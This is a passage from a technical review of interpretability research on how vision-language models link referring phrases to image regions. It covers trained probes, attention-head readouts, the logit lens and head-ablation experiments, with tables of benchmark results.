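Function words such as "the" and "on" scored higher than words for relations and actions, although they refer to nothing by themselves. Corradini and colleagues suggest that information about the referent spreads through the tokens of a phrase. To test this, they ran the model on words in isolation. Relative to nouns, function words kept only 60% of their score, attributes kept 91%, and spatial words kept 108%. These figures suggest that "on" gets its information from the words around it, while "left" is nearly as useful alone as the noun is. They do not show how much the scores fell overall, since the nouns' scores may have fallen a lot too.

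Another test gradually covered the image with grey, starting with the parts the map marked most strongly, and measured how much less likely the model became to produce the phrase. Averaged over the steps, the effect was 0.543 for the probe's maps, 0.386 for maps of the model's attention and 0.310 for random maps. The model evidently uses these regions when it produces the phrase. But an outline drawn by a person would probably also pass, so the test provides little evidence about the hidden states.

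### Two objects of the same kind

The most informative test uses pairs of phrases for the same photograph. Corradini and colleagues collected 2,971 pairs from 1,238 images in the RefCOCO validation set. The phrases in each pair refer to different objects of the same category, such as two dogs. A probe that has only learned what dogs look like cannot identify which dog a phrase refers to.

Their main measure is target preference, which appears to be the share of comparisons in which the map favours the correct object over the other one. They give no formula, but only three pairs differed in a relation or action, and the target preference for those pairs was 0.833, or five out of six, which fits two comparisons per pair, one for each phrase. A map that ignores the phrase would favour the same dog both times and be right once, so the chance level would be exactly one half. Size, prominence and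 a central position cannot raise this score, although they could help the probes in the earlier studies.

The researchers also measured the margin, which is how much more strongly the map marks the correct object than the other one. If the map ignores the phrase, the two margins in each pair cancel out, so the average margin is zero.

They repeated the test, but gave the model the phrase with a blank image or an unrelated photograph. The probe then compared the resulting states of the phrase's tokens with the patches of the original photograph. The table shows the results for all pairs and for a stricter set of 217 pairs, in which the two phrases share a noun but one contains "left" and the other "right".

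| Pairs | Image behind the token states | Preference, modifiers | Preference, nouns | Margin, modifiers | Margin, nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Correct | 0.776 | 0.779 | 0.203 | 0.242 |
| All | Blank | 0.703 | 0.705 | 0.112 | 0.137 |
| All | Unrelated | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.121 | 0.146 |
| Left/right | Correct | 0.772 | 0.795 | 0.220 | 0.293 |
| Left/right | Blank | 0.677 | 0.744 | 0.115 | 0.193 |
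| Left/right | Unrelated | 0.705 | 0.749 | 0.131 | 0.204 |

With the correct image, the maps favour the correct object in more than three quarters of comparisons. The noun maps do so as reliably as the modifier maps, and by larger margins. Corradini and colleagues conclude that information about which object is meant is spread over the whole phrase rather than confined to words like "left".

### How much survives a blank image

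The scores in the blank-image rows are surprisingly high. The token states in this condition contain nothing about the photograph, so the model cannot have used them to record which dog the phrase refers to. If chance is one half, the share of the above-chance preference that survives for modifiers is

(0.703 − 0.5) / (0.776 − 0.5) = 0.203 / 0.276 = 0.74.

For nouns the share is 73%, and with an unrelated photograph it is 78% for both. Corradini and colleagues emphasise the drop and take it as a sign that the information is not purely linguistic. That is reasonable, but the part that remains is larger than the drop, and the probe may have produced that part by matching phrases to regions itself.

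The state of "left" contains the word's meaning even when the image is blank, and the patch states encode each patch's position. A pair probe trained on 2,500 labelled images can therefore learn to match "left" with patches on the left side. It then favours the left dog over the right one without recognising dogs. This shortcut could work for most of the test, because 2,578 of the 2,971 pairs differ in a spatial expression. Only 173 pairs differ in an attribute such as colour, and the paper does not report blank-image results for them separately.

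The 74% depends on the measure. The margin for modifiers falls from 0.203 to 0.112, so only 55% of it remains. The maps still tend to favour the correct dog, but less clearly.

It is hard to tell from this control exactly how much the probe contributes. The probe was trained on states from the correct image, so part of the drop with a blank image may come from the mismatch with its training data rather than from missing information. Training a new probe on blank-image states would show how well the probe can match words with patches by itself, and it might well score above 0.703.

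The other uncertainty works in the opposite direction. The full probe also uses the model's attention, but the description of this control mentions replacing only the token states. If the attention weights still came from the original photograph, they could have contained information about the referent. The effect would probably be small, because in a separate test, adding the attention-based costs raised the margin for spatial words by only 0.031, much less than the 0.112 that remained with a blank image.

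Qwen2.5-VL may still link phrases with regions. Its token states may contain the finished match, while the probe uses an easier method. But the score of 0.776 can't be credited to the model's own matching, because a probe can reach 0.703 without it.

The blank-image results also mean that a noun's ability to identify the referent may come largely from the modifier. With a blank image, a noun's state can favour the correct dog more often than chance only if it contains information about the word "left" or "right". In the left/right pairs, these states were correct in 74.4% of comparisons. If states without access to the modifier were right half the time, at least 49% of the noun states must have had access, even if every state with access was right. In "left dog", the noun comes after the modifier, so its state can include information from it directly. In "dog on the left", the noun's state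 could still include that information if the prompt already contained the phrase.

Corradini and colleagues tried to exclude this explanation by letting the model describe images freely and selecting cases in which it produced the noun before the spatial modifier. They report that the noun's state already contained significant information about the intended object, and that the modifier's state distinguished the object better. This evidence is more interesting because it suggests that the model may have selected an object before generating the word that singles it out. But models tend to describe prominent objects first. Ruling out prominence as the explanation would require comparing the noun's map with a map that marks the most prominent object of that kind.

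### One model, different layers and amounts of data

Corradini and colleagues also report the settings in which their probe does badly. Before the main experiments, they tested six layers in each of four models, using 500 training images and the version of the probe without attention-based costs. The table gives mean IoU in percent, and its columns show how far through the language model each layer is.

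| Model | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | Second-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.5 | 35.2 | 41.1 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 29.6 | 42.4 | 37.4 | 32.9 | 26.6 | 26.1 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 13.9 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 13.9 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the score falls from 41.1% at layer 27 to 27.1% at layer 36, the last layer. The share of phrases with an IoU of at least 0.5 falls more, from 40.9% to 9.7%. A researcher who probed only the last layer might have concluded that the model hardly grounds phrases. The best layer also differs between the two Qwen models, so researchers cannot simply reuse the best setting from an earlier model.

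The last layer's image tokens are a poor choice for a pair probe because training does not reward keeping them informative. No later layer uses them, and a language model's training loss applies to the text it produces.

In *Analysis-by-Proxy*, Baron, Dorfman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of probe. They examined the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit uses to interpret its instructions. They trained a small Q-Former on each layer's states to draw a box around the object an instruction refers to, such as the third scooter from the left. The labels were boxes that Qwen2.5-VL had produced when prompted. Probes on intermediate layers learned much faster and made smaller errors than probes on the early layers or the last few. The probe that learned fastest read only the instruction tokens, from layers 15 to 24 (the model's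 layers are numbered 0 to 27).

The editor uses only the last layer. On 200 scenes with several similar objects, it changed only the correct object in 57.5% of cases, while Qwen2.5-VL drew a correct box in 89.0%. Baron and colleagues note that the editor might also be bad at using the information it receives. When they drew the probe's predicted box on the image and trained the editor to follow such boxes, its edits improved. The intermediate layers thus contained useful location information that the editor had not been getting, or not in a form it could use.

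The amount of training data had an even larger effect than the choice of layer. The next table shows the mean IoU of the best version of OTTER on layer 27 of Qwen2.5-VL.

| Training images | 50 | 100 | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU (%) | 22.3 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 45.8 |

The score with 50 images is less than half the score with 2,500, although the model, layer and probe are the same. By comparison, the best and worst of eleven versions of the probe differed by only 2.1 points at the largest size. The score was still rising by about a point between 2,000 and 2,500 images, so a probe of this kind could score higher than 45.8%.

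### A failed probe on a capable model

On InternVL3.5-2B, the probe never scores above 15.6%, and fewer than 2% of its maps reach an IoU of 0.5 at any layer. These low scores are notable because the model seems to be good at phrase grounding. Wang and colleagues, who developed it, report 88.7% accuracy on the RefCOCO validation set, almost the same as the 89.1% they list for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

The scores developers report for their own models can be too high, so independent tests are a useful check. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a different model, but its developers also ran many models through the same evaluation procedure. The table shows average accuracy across the RefCOCO family, both as published by a model's own developers and as measured in this comparison. The published figure for Qwen3-VL-2B comes from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

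| Model | Best probe, mean IoU (%) | Published accuracy when prompted (%) | Accuracy in the ZAYA1 comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.1 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 42.4 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 15.6 | 85.5 | 82.9 |

The three models draw the right box about equally often, but the probe works on only two of them. The probe marks patches rather than drawing boxes, so its scores aren't on the same scale as the box-drawing accuracies, but this is true for all three models.

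*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) conflicts with the other sources on InternVL3.5-2B. It gives the model a grounding score of 30.6, compared with 82.6 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 79.0 for the next larger InternVL3.5. The low score probably comes from a fault in the evaluation procedure, perhaps in how it handles coordinates. Such a fault can easily make a capable model score badly, as happened with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, but it is unlikely to make an incapable model draw the right box more than 80% of the time.

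Information that links phrases to regions must therefore pass through InternVL3.5-2B's states, and the probe missed it. Corradini and colleagues write that their "current generic adapter/head combination" does not yet expose comparably useful information in these models, but they do not claim that the models lack it. They also warn that a badly chosen layer can make a model appear weak even when its intermediate states contain usable information.

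The choice of layer is unlikely to explain this failure, because the probe did about equally badly at all six depths. Too little training data does not fully explain it either, because training on the same 500 images gave 41% and 42% on the Qwen models, and training on only 50 images gave 22% on Qwen2.5-VL.

The scores are too low for the missing link between phrase and region to be the main problem, and the probe seems to have failed at something more basic. InternVL3.5-2B's scores are between 13.5% and 15.6%, close to the 13% from comparing Qwen's states without a learned projection. A probe that ignored the phrase and marked people and other large objects should do better. It would need patch states that distinguish a person from the background, which a model that can name and locate objects surely has.

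One possible cause is the way InternVL models arrange their image tokens. The language model receives a large photograph as a set of tiles plus a thumbnail of the whole image. Each tile and the thumbnail become a grid of 16 by 16 tokens, so six tiles lead to 7 × 256 = 1,792 image tokens. The first 16 tokens are the top row of the first tile, and the next 16 are its second row. If software written for a single grid treated all the tokens as one large image, it would place the second group to the right of the first instead of below it, and misplace most of the patches. The outlines used as labels would then not match the patches, and the probe could learn almost nothing at any layer.

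Whether this happened is unknown, but other work makes it unlikely that InternVL's tokens lack information about location. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, studied the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, which uses the same image encoder as the smaller model. They trained linear classifiers to predict each image token's row and column from its hidden state. Accuracy was low when the tokens entered the language model, rose quickly, and peaked around layer 7.

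To test which image tokens the model needs to draw a box, Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens covering an object with an average image token. The model's localisation score, averaged over three IoU thresholds, fell from 72.6% to 11.3%. When they replaced about as many tokens at random, it fell by a few points at most. The model thus relies on the tokens at the object's position, which are the ones a patch-based probe should mark.

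They then replaced the object's tokens in only one of the two views. The score fell by 36.4 points for the thumbnail and by 9.7 points for the tiles. A probe on an InternVL model should therefore include the thumbnail and treat it as a separate grid. Each image contained only one object of the requested kind, so these results concern finding a dog, for example, rather than choosing between two dogs.

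A researcher could test the explanation with a positive control, using the same software to train a probe that marks every person in an image, with no phrase involved. If this probe also stayed near 14% on InternVL3.5-2B, the software would almost certainly be extracting or arranging the patches incorrectly. If it succeeded, the next step would be to give the original probe more training images and a more flexible formula.

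The probe's scores on Gemma-3-4B are just as low and vary even less between layers, which again suggests a technical fault. But neither the RefCOCO comparisons by Wang and colleagues nor the ZAYA1 report includes Gemma-3-4B, so it is less clear that the model has a grounding ability that the probe should have detected.

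## Reading attention heads and switching them off

A trained probe may succeed because it learned to link phrases to regions itself, or fail because it lacked data or a suitable formula. Researchers can avoid both problems by using parts that the model already has. Its attention weights show how much each token draws from each image region, and its output layer can turn any hidden state into a word. These readouts need little or no training on region labels, but they don't show whether the model uses that information. To test that, researchers switch attention heads off and check how the model's answers change.

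### Heads that point to the referent

Li, Yatskar and colleagues (*VisualBERT*, 2019) looked for such heads in a model that, like UNITER, processes words and detected regions in one encoder. They examined all 144 heads on Flickr30k Entities before training the model on any labelled task. For each phrase, they ignored a head's weights on other words and checked whether the region with the highest weight was the labelled one. Some heads were highly accurate, especially in the higher layers.

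The attention probe in *Behind the Scene* combined all of UNITER's heads and barely beat chance, but its task was harder to do from attention weights. It had to accept or reject each pair of phrase and region, so it needed one threshold for all images. Li and colleagues only compared regions within an image. They also noted that some accurate heads gave little weight to the image. Such a head might give all the regions together 10% of its weight, and most of that to the correct region.

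Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found a way to select useful heads in newer models without region labels. They used the attention from the last token of the prompt, which can draw on the whole phrase. Their first criterion is the share of this attention that goes to the image,

*S<sub>h</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *a<sub>h</sub>*(*t*, *j*),

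where *t* is the last prompt token and *j* runs over the image tokens. Most heads have a low share. Kang and colleagues kept those above a threshold, which was 0.24 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

The second criterion favours heads whose attention forms compact clusters. They marked every patch with above-average attention, grouped neighbouring marked patches into clusters, and computed the spatial entropy

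*H* = −Σ<sub>i</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* log *p<sub>i</sub>*,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of marked patches in cluster *i*. If all the marked patches form one cluster, *H* is 0. If they form four clusters of equal size, *H* is log 4, or 1.39.

For each of 1,000 RefCOCO training examples, they listed the ten remaining heads with the lowest entropy. The three heads that appeared most often became the model's "localization heads". To ground a new phrase, they smoothed these heads' attention maps, added them together, kept the strongest part and drew a box around it. The table compares the results with Shikra, a model trained to write box coordinates. All figures are percent accuracy at IoU 0.5 on validation sets.

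| Method | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 73.2 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| Three heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.5 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Three heads, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Boxes written by Shikra-13B | 87.8 | 82.9 | 82.6 |

Kang and colleagues used the same three heads for every image. When they instead picked the three best heads for each image separately, accuracy for the larger LLaVA-1.5 on RefCOCO fell from 87.2% to 67.4%. A head's attention can form a compact cluster around anything in a single image, but a head that forms compact clusters in many images usually attends to what the phrase describes. Both criteria for choosing heads were needed, since accuracy was 23.9% with only the share of attention and 31.3% with only the entropy.

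These scores are good evidence that the models encode the referent. Each head works like a pair probe, but it uses the model's own projections, which no researcher trained afterwards on region labels. The model itself must therefore have matched the phrase to the region.

The model's written answers can understate this information. When LLaVA-1.5-7B had to write the box as text, Chien and colleagues measured 56.14% on the same validation set, 30 points lower than Kang and colleagues got from three of its heads. The two procedures differ in other ways too, but a model that writes poor boxes may still encode the referent in its activations.

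### Turning hidden states into words

Another readout, called the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to hidden states from earlier layers. The output layer normally turns the last hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Applying it to an image token halfway through the model gives the word that the token most resembles.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tried this method on 170 photographs with LLaVA-1.5. In the best layer for each photograph, 23.7% of the tokens covering an object produced the name of its class. That layer was on average about three quarters of the way through the model. Some of the other tokens produced more specific words, such as fragments of "diamond" for the pattern on a sweater, so more than 23.7% were informative. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives a similar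 example of a plate whose tokens produce "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on.

The method works less well on other models. Neo and colleagues found the correct class name at only 6.5% of the tokens in Qwen2-VL-2B. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the logit lens often fails on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, and attributes this to local image information spreading from image tokens to text tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because Corradini and colleagues used their trained probe, OTTER, to find useful information in the image tokens of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The tokens may contain the information in a form that the output layer cannot turn into the right word. The logit lens is a linear probe with fixed weights, so it can fail for the same reasons as any other linear probe.

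In models that process the image before the phrase, the logit lens on image tokens can at best find both dogs, so something else is needed to determine which one the phrase refers to.

Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, addressed this by comparing image tokens with the model's answer. They averaged the hidden states of the answer's tokens and computed

score(*j*) = cos(*h*<sub>answer</sub>, *v<sub>j</sub>*)

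for each image token *j*. The state of "blue" in an answer about a ball can include information about the ball. The logit lens only looks for something blue anywhere in the picture, such as the sky.

They used the highest score in each image to predict whether the model's answer was correct or a hallucination. The table shows average precision for Qwen2-VL-7B, with 250 test questions per category. The last column uses the probability the model gave its own answer.

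| Questions about | Random scores | Logit lens | Answer and image states | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.911 | 0.839 |
| Comparisons | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.685 | 0.567 |
| Spatial relations | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.655 | 0.647 |
| Counting | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.889 | 0.956 |

The logit lens was close to random for attributes, comparisons and relations. Comparing the states directly worked better for all three. For spatial relations, however, it barely beat the answer's own probability, so this result is weak evidence that these states connect "left" with a place in the image.

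This study's choice of layers matters for pair probes. Phukan and colleagues also tested a second model, InternLM-XComposer2, and combining its image states from layer 13 with its answer states from layer 27 was consistently one of the two best options. OTTER takes both kinds of state from the same layer, as did the direct comparison that failed for Corradini and colleagues. Either method might do better with image states from an earlier layer.

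### Attention without reliance

A high attention weight does not prove that a model relies on a region. The head multiplies the weight by *V* *h<sub>j</sub>*, which may be a very small vector. Later layers may also not use the head's output, or another head may supply the same information.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* found that real and hallucinated objects receive equally strong attention in the middle and later layers. It also found that some hallucinations persist when the attended region is masked, because the model predicts the object from its surroundings. In those cases, the model does not need the region it attends to for its answer. Kang and colleagues did not switch off their localization heads, so their work shows that the referent is encoded but not that the model uses these heads to find it.

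Neo and colleagues intervened on tokens rather than heads. In LLaVA-1.5, they replaced the tokens covering an object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 out of 576, with an average image token. The model then failed 87% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Replacing 40 random tokens caused no errors. The model therefore needs the tokens at the object's position, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues later confirmed for boxes, but the experiment does not show how information gets from those tokens to the answer.

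### Switching off twenty heads

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, searched for the heads that carry this information. Earlier work on text-only language models had identified "retrieval heads", a small set of heads that copy relevant facts from a long text into the answer. Park and colleagues looked for the equivalent in models that draw boxes around objects. They wrote the existing ways of scoring a head in one general form,

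score(*l*, *h*) = Ω<sub>s</sub> [ (1/|*Q<sub>s</sub>*|) Σ<sub>*t* ∈ *Q<sub>s</sub>*</sub> Φ<sub>*j* ∈ *K<sub>s</sub>*</sub> *a<sub>l,h</sub>*(*t*, *j*) ].

Here *a<sub>l,h</sub>*(*t*, *j*) is the attention weight from text token *t* to image token *j* in head *h* of layer *l*. *K<sub>s</sub>* contains the image tokens that overlap the correct box in example *s*. *Q<sub>s</sub>* contains either the answer tokens or the prompt tokens that specify the target. Φ either adds up the weights on the correct box or checks whether the highest weight falls inside it. Ω combines the examples by averaging their scores or counting how often a head ranks near the top.

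These three choices give eight scoring rules. Park and colleagues judged each rule by how much accuracy fell when they switched off the heads it ranked highest. They chose the rule that uses the answer tokens, the sum and the average. Under this rule, a head that gives the referent's patches 2% of each answer token's attention scores 0.02. Very few heads score that high. In the four models they studied most closely, at most 4% scored above even 0.005.

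They switched off a head by setting its output to zero and leaving everything else in place. They chose the heads using 200 labelled RefCOCO examples. The table shows percentage accuracy on the RefCOCO validation set as they switched off more of the top-ranked heads.

| Model | All heads on | Top 5 off | Top 10 off | Top 20 off | 20 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 79.3 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 86.1 |
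| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 84.1 | 33.4 | 20.4 | 91.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 92.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 32.1 | 88.9 |

Switching off the 20 selected heads, which make up between 1.7% and 2.6% of the heads in these models, cut accuracy by up to 85 points, while switching off 20 random heads cut it by at most 1.6. This largely answers the objection to reading attention, because the researchers used attention only to choose candidate heads and then tested whether accuracy depended on them.

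Accuracy can fall suddenly as more heads are switched off. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off the top head lowered accuracy by about one point and switching off the top five lowered it by seven, but switching off the next five as well lowered it by another 70. The heads apparently compensate for one another, so a researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

The same four models' scores also collapsed on RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg and two other benchmarks. On Toloka, a crowd-sourced set with more varied wording, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 67.4% to 1.1%. On RefSpatialBench, whose 100 phrases emphasise spatial relations, it fell from 43.0% to 0.0%. Park and colleagues tested seven more models on only 500 RefCOCO examples, and their scores fell from 68.8–93.0% to 5.0–21.4%. The eleven models are built on eight different language models.

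Random heads are a fairly weak baseline, since most heads attend little to the image. Park and colleagues also compared their heads with those that earlier methods select, including Kang and colleagues' localization heads, and found that their own had a much larger effect. So the heads whose attention maps show the referent most clearly are not the ones the model depends on most. A stricter comparison would use heads that attend to the image just as much but not to the referent.

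### What the heads contribute

When the top heads were off, the models still wrote boxes in the correct format but put them in the wrong place. Park and colleagues' count of well-formed boxes largely rules out the possibility that the grounding failures came from models no longer producing usable text. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, used probes to find heads for eight functions, such as recognising objects or doing arithmetic, and then suppressed the top 10% for each. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 66% of the arithmetic questions correctly with random heads suppressed and 0% with the selected heads suppressed. Suppressing heads for unrelated functions did less damage, which suggests some specialisation, but the score of zero could also reflect answers that no longer made sense.

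Yet losing the link between phrase and region cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy. When Dong and colleagues used "the one" as the phrase, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL still scored 35.1% on RefCOCO. If switching off the heads only stopped a model from matching phrases to regions, it could still box prominent objects and should score near that level. With them off, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 7.5%. These heads therefore seem to carry the location of whatever object the model has selected, and the selection may happen elsewhere.

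The wrong boxes could help settle this. If a model without these heads draws a neat box around the other dog, it has lost the link to the phrase, whereas a box on the grass means it has lost the location. Park and colleagues counted both errors as mislocated.

The heads also matter for tasks that don't involve boxes. The table shows the percent accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the heads that Park and colleagues selected on RefCOCO.

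| Task | All heads on | Top 20 off | 20 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting (CountBenchQA) | 83.9 | 61.5 | 84.1 |
| Object attributes (VAW) | 63.8 | 40.5 | 63.7 |
| Spatial questions (CV-Bench) | 75.1 | 53.3 | 71.9 |
| Estimating object sizes (SpatialRGPT) | 36.1 | 21.8 | 39.5 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 71.5 | 61.7 | 72.0 |

These drops are smaller than those for boxes, partly because guessing helps more when a question has only a few possible answers. They still show that the heads do more than help write coordinates, since naming the colour of a jacket requires a model to use the right part of the image but not to report where it is.

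Many of these heads seem to come from the language model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B have different image encoders but the same language backbone, Qwen2.5-7B. In Park and colleagues' published lists, the two models' top 20 heads on RefCOCO have 15 positions in common, while chance alone would produce about 0.5 matches on average. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which share Qwen3-8B, have 18 in common.

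Park and colleagues also paired models and switched off heads in one at the positions found in the other. This did nearly as much damage as switching off the model's own top heads, and sometimes more. For example, Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B both build on Llama 3. Magma scored 7.8% without its own top 20 heads and 0.0% without the heads at the positions found in LLaVA-NeXT. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 also share a mechanism, which makes it even less likely that OTTER's failure on InternVL3.5-2B was due to an unusual way of grounding phrases in that model. However, Park and colleagues tested only the 8-billion-parameter versions.

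Finding these heads also takes little data. Five to ten labelled examples gave nearly the same top 20 heads as 200 examples did, whereas OTTER was still improving at 2,500. The scoring rule has no weights to learn and only ranks 784 or 1,152 heads. When a probe with hundreds of thousands of weights fails on a small dataset, this kind of search is an easy second test.

### When the model makes the link

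Researchers who probe the tokens of a phrase assume that the model links the phrase to a region while processing it. If the model makes that link only when it writes the answer, their probes will fail however good the formula is. Park and colleagues found that heads scored from the answer tokens were usually more important than heads scored from the prompt, and suggested that the signal is strongest as the model produces the answer. The table gives RefCOCO accuracy in percent after switching off heads chosen in each way. Lower accuracy means the heads mattered more.

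| Model | 10 off, scored from answer | 10 off, scored from prompt | 20 off, scored from answer | 20 off, scored from prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.6 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.4 | 80.5 | 20.4 | 51.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 12.4 | 39.1 | 8.8 | 15.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.5 | 71.5 | 32.0 | 45.7 |

The difference is large for Qwen3-VL-8B but negligible for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It also depends on how many heads are switched off. With 50 off, the heads scored from the prompt mattered slightly more in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. In InternVL3.5-8B, the scoring rule had a bigger effect than the choice of tokens. With 20 heads off, accuracy was 64.0% when the rule checked only where the highest weight fell and 32.0% when it added up the weights.

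The table shows which tokens are better for finding important heads, but not at which tokens those heads act. Whichever tokens the researchers used to score a head, they switched it off at every token in both the prompt and the answer. Scoring from the prompt is also at a disadvantage, because it averages over several tokens, and those before the end of the phrase dilute the score. Kang and colleagues used only the last prompt token, and their three heads located the referent before the model had written any of its answer.

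Neo and colleagues tested timing more directly in LLaVA-1.5 by blocking attention between particular tokens. They asked questions such as "What is on the bed?" and prevented the last token, from which the model predicts the answer, from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. When they blocked this connection in all layers, the model kept 67% of its original performance, so in most cases the information must have reached the last token by another route, perhaps through the words of the question.

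Blocking the connection in only some layers hints at the order in which information moves through the model. For the last token, layers 15 to 24 mattered most, and blocking layers 1 to 10 or 5 to 14 had almost no effect. Schaumlöffel and colleagues instead blocked attention to the object from all the tokens that follow the image. LLaVA-1.5's performance dropped most when they blocked early to middle layers, and blocking later layers made little difference. One explanation is that the words of the prompt collect information about the object first, and the last token then draws on both these words and the image. The two teams used different tasks and blocked different numbers of layers at once, so this order is only tentative.

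Schaumlöffel and colleagues also copied activations from one run to another. They ran a model on a photograph and on an edited version from which they had removed the object. They then took a single head's output at the prompt tokens in the first run and inserted it into the second. To measure the effect, they used perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The share of the gap that the head closes is

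*MF* = (*P*<sub>removed</sub> − *P*<sub>copied</sub>) / (*P*<sub>removed</sub> − *P*<sub>original</sub>).

A head scores 1 if it restores everything and 0 if it restores nothing. Most heads were near 0, but a few had large values, mainly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5 and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5-8B. The answer tokens in the second run had access only to an image without the object, so the copied information must have come through the prompt. Part of the gain may reflect information that the object is present rather than where it is. The test also covered only 50 images, none with two objects of the requested kind.

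The phrase tokens therefore hold some relevant information, but a probe on them may miss what the model collects at later tokens. A more complete search would also cover the last prompt token and the answer tokens. The layer also matters. Park and colleagues' top heads for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RefCOCO are all in layers 14 to 19, so a probe on the text tokens of earlier layers would read them before these heads have added anything. This is consistent with Baron and colleagues' fastest-learning probe on the same model, which used the instruction tokens from layers 15 to 24.

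Park and colleagues did not report an experiment that switched off the important heads only at the prompt tokens, and then only at the answer tokens. Such an experiment would measure how much each stage contributes.

### Where the evidence comes from, and what it is

Attention weights show where a head draws information from, but not what that information is. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest combining their method with copying activations.

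Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested what the models use to predict boxes by copying randomly chosen object tokens into the area around an object, so that parts of a face, for example, might appear in the wrong places. The predicted boxes grew to match the enlarged area. They concluded that models mainly use the extent of the tokens that resemble the object, whatever their arrangement. When they shuffled the tokens within an object, LLaVA-1.5-7B's localisation score stayed at 35.3%, as expected if arrangement doesn't matter. But InternVL3.5-8B's score fell from 72.6% to 37.7%, so that model must also use the arrangement.

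Park and colleagues' method also requires a model that can answer with a box, because they select heads using the tokens of that answer and measure the effect of switching those heads off by the accuracy of the box. All eleven of their models can do this. UNITER and ViLT would need an added output component, and the selected heads might reflect that component's training. BLIP-2 writes text, but its 32 image vectors have no fixed places in the image, so no set of tokens *K<sub>s</sub>* covers the referent.
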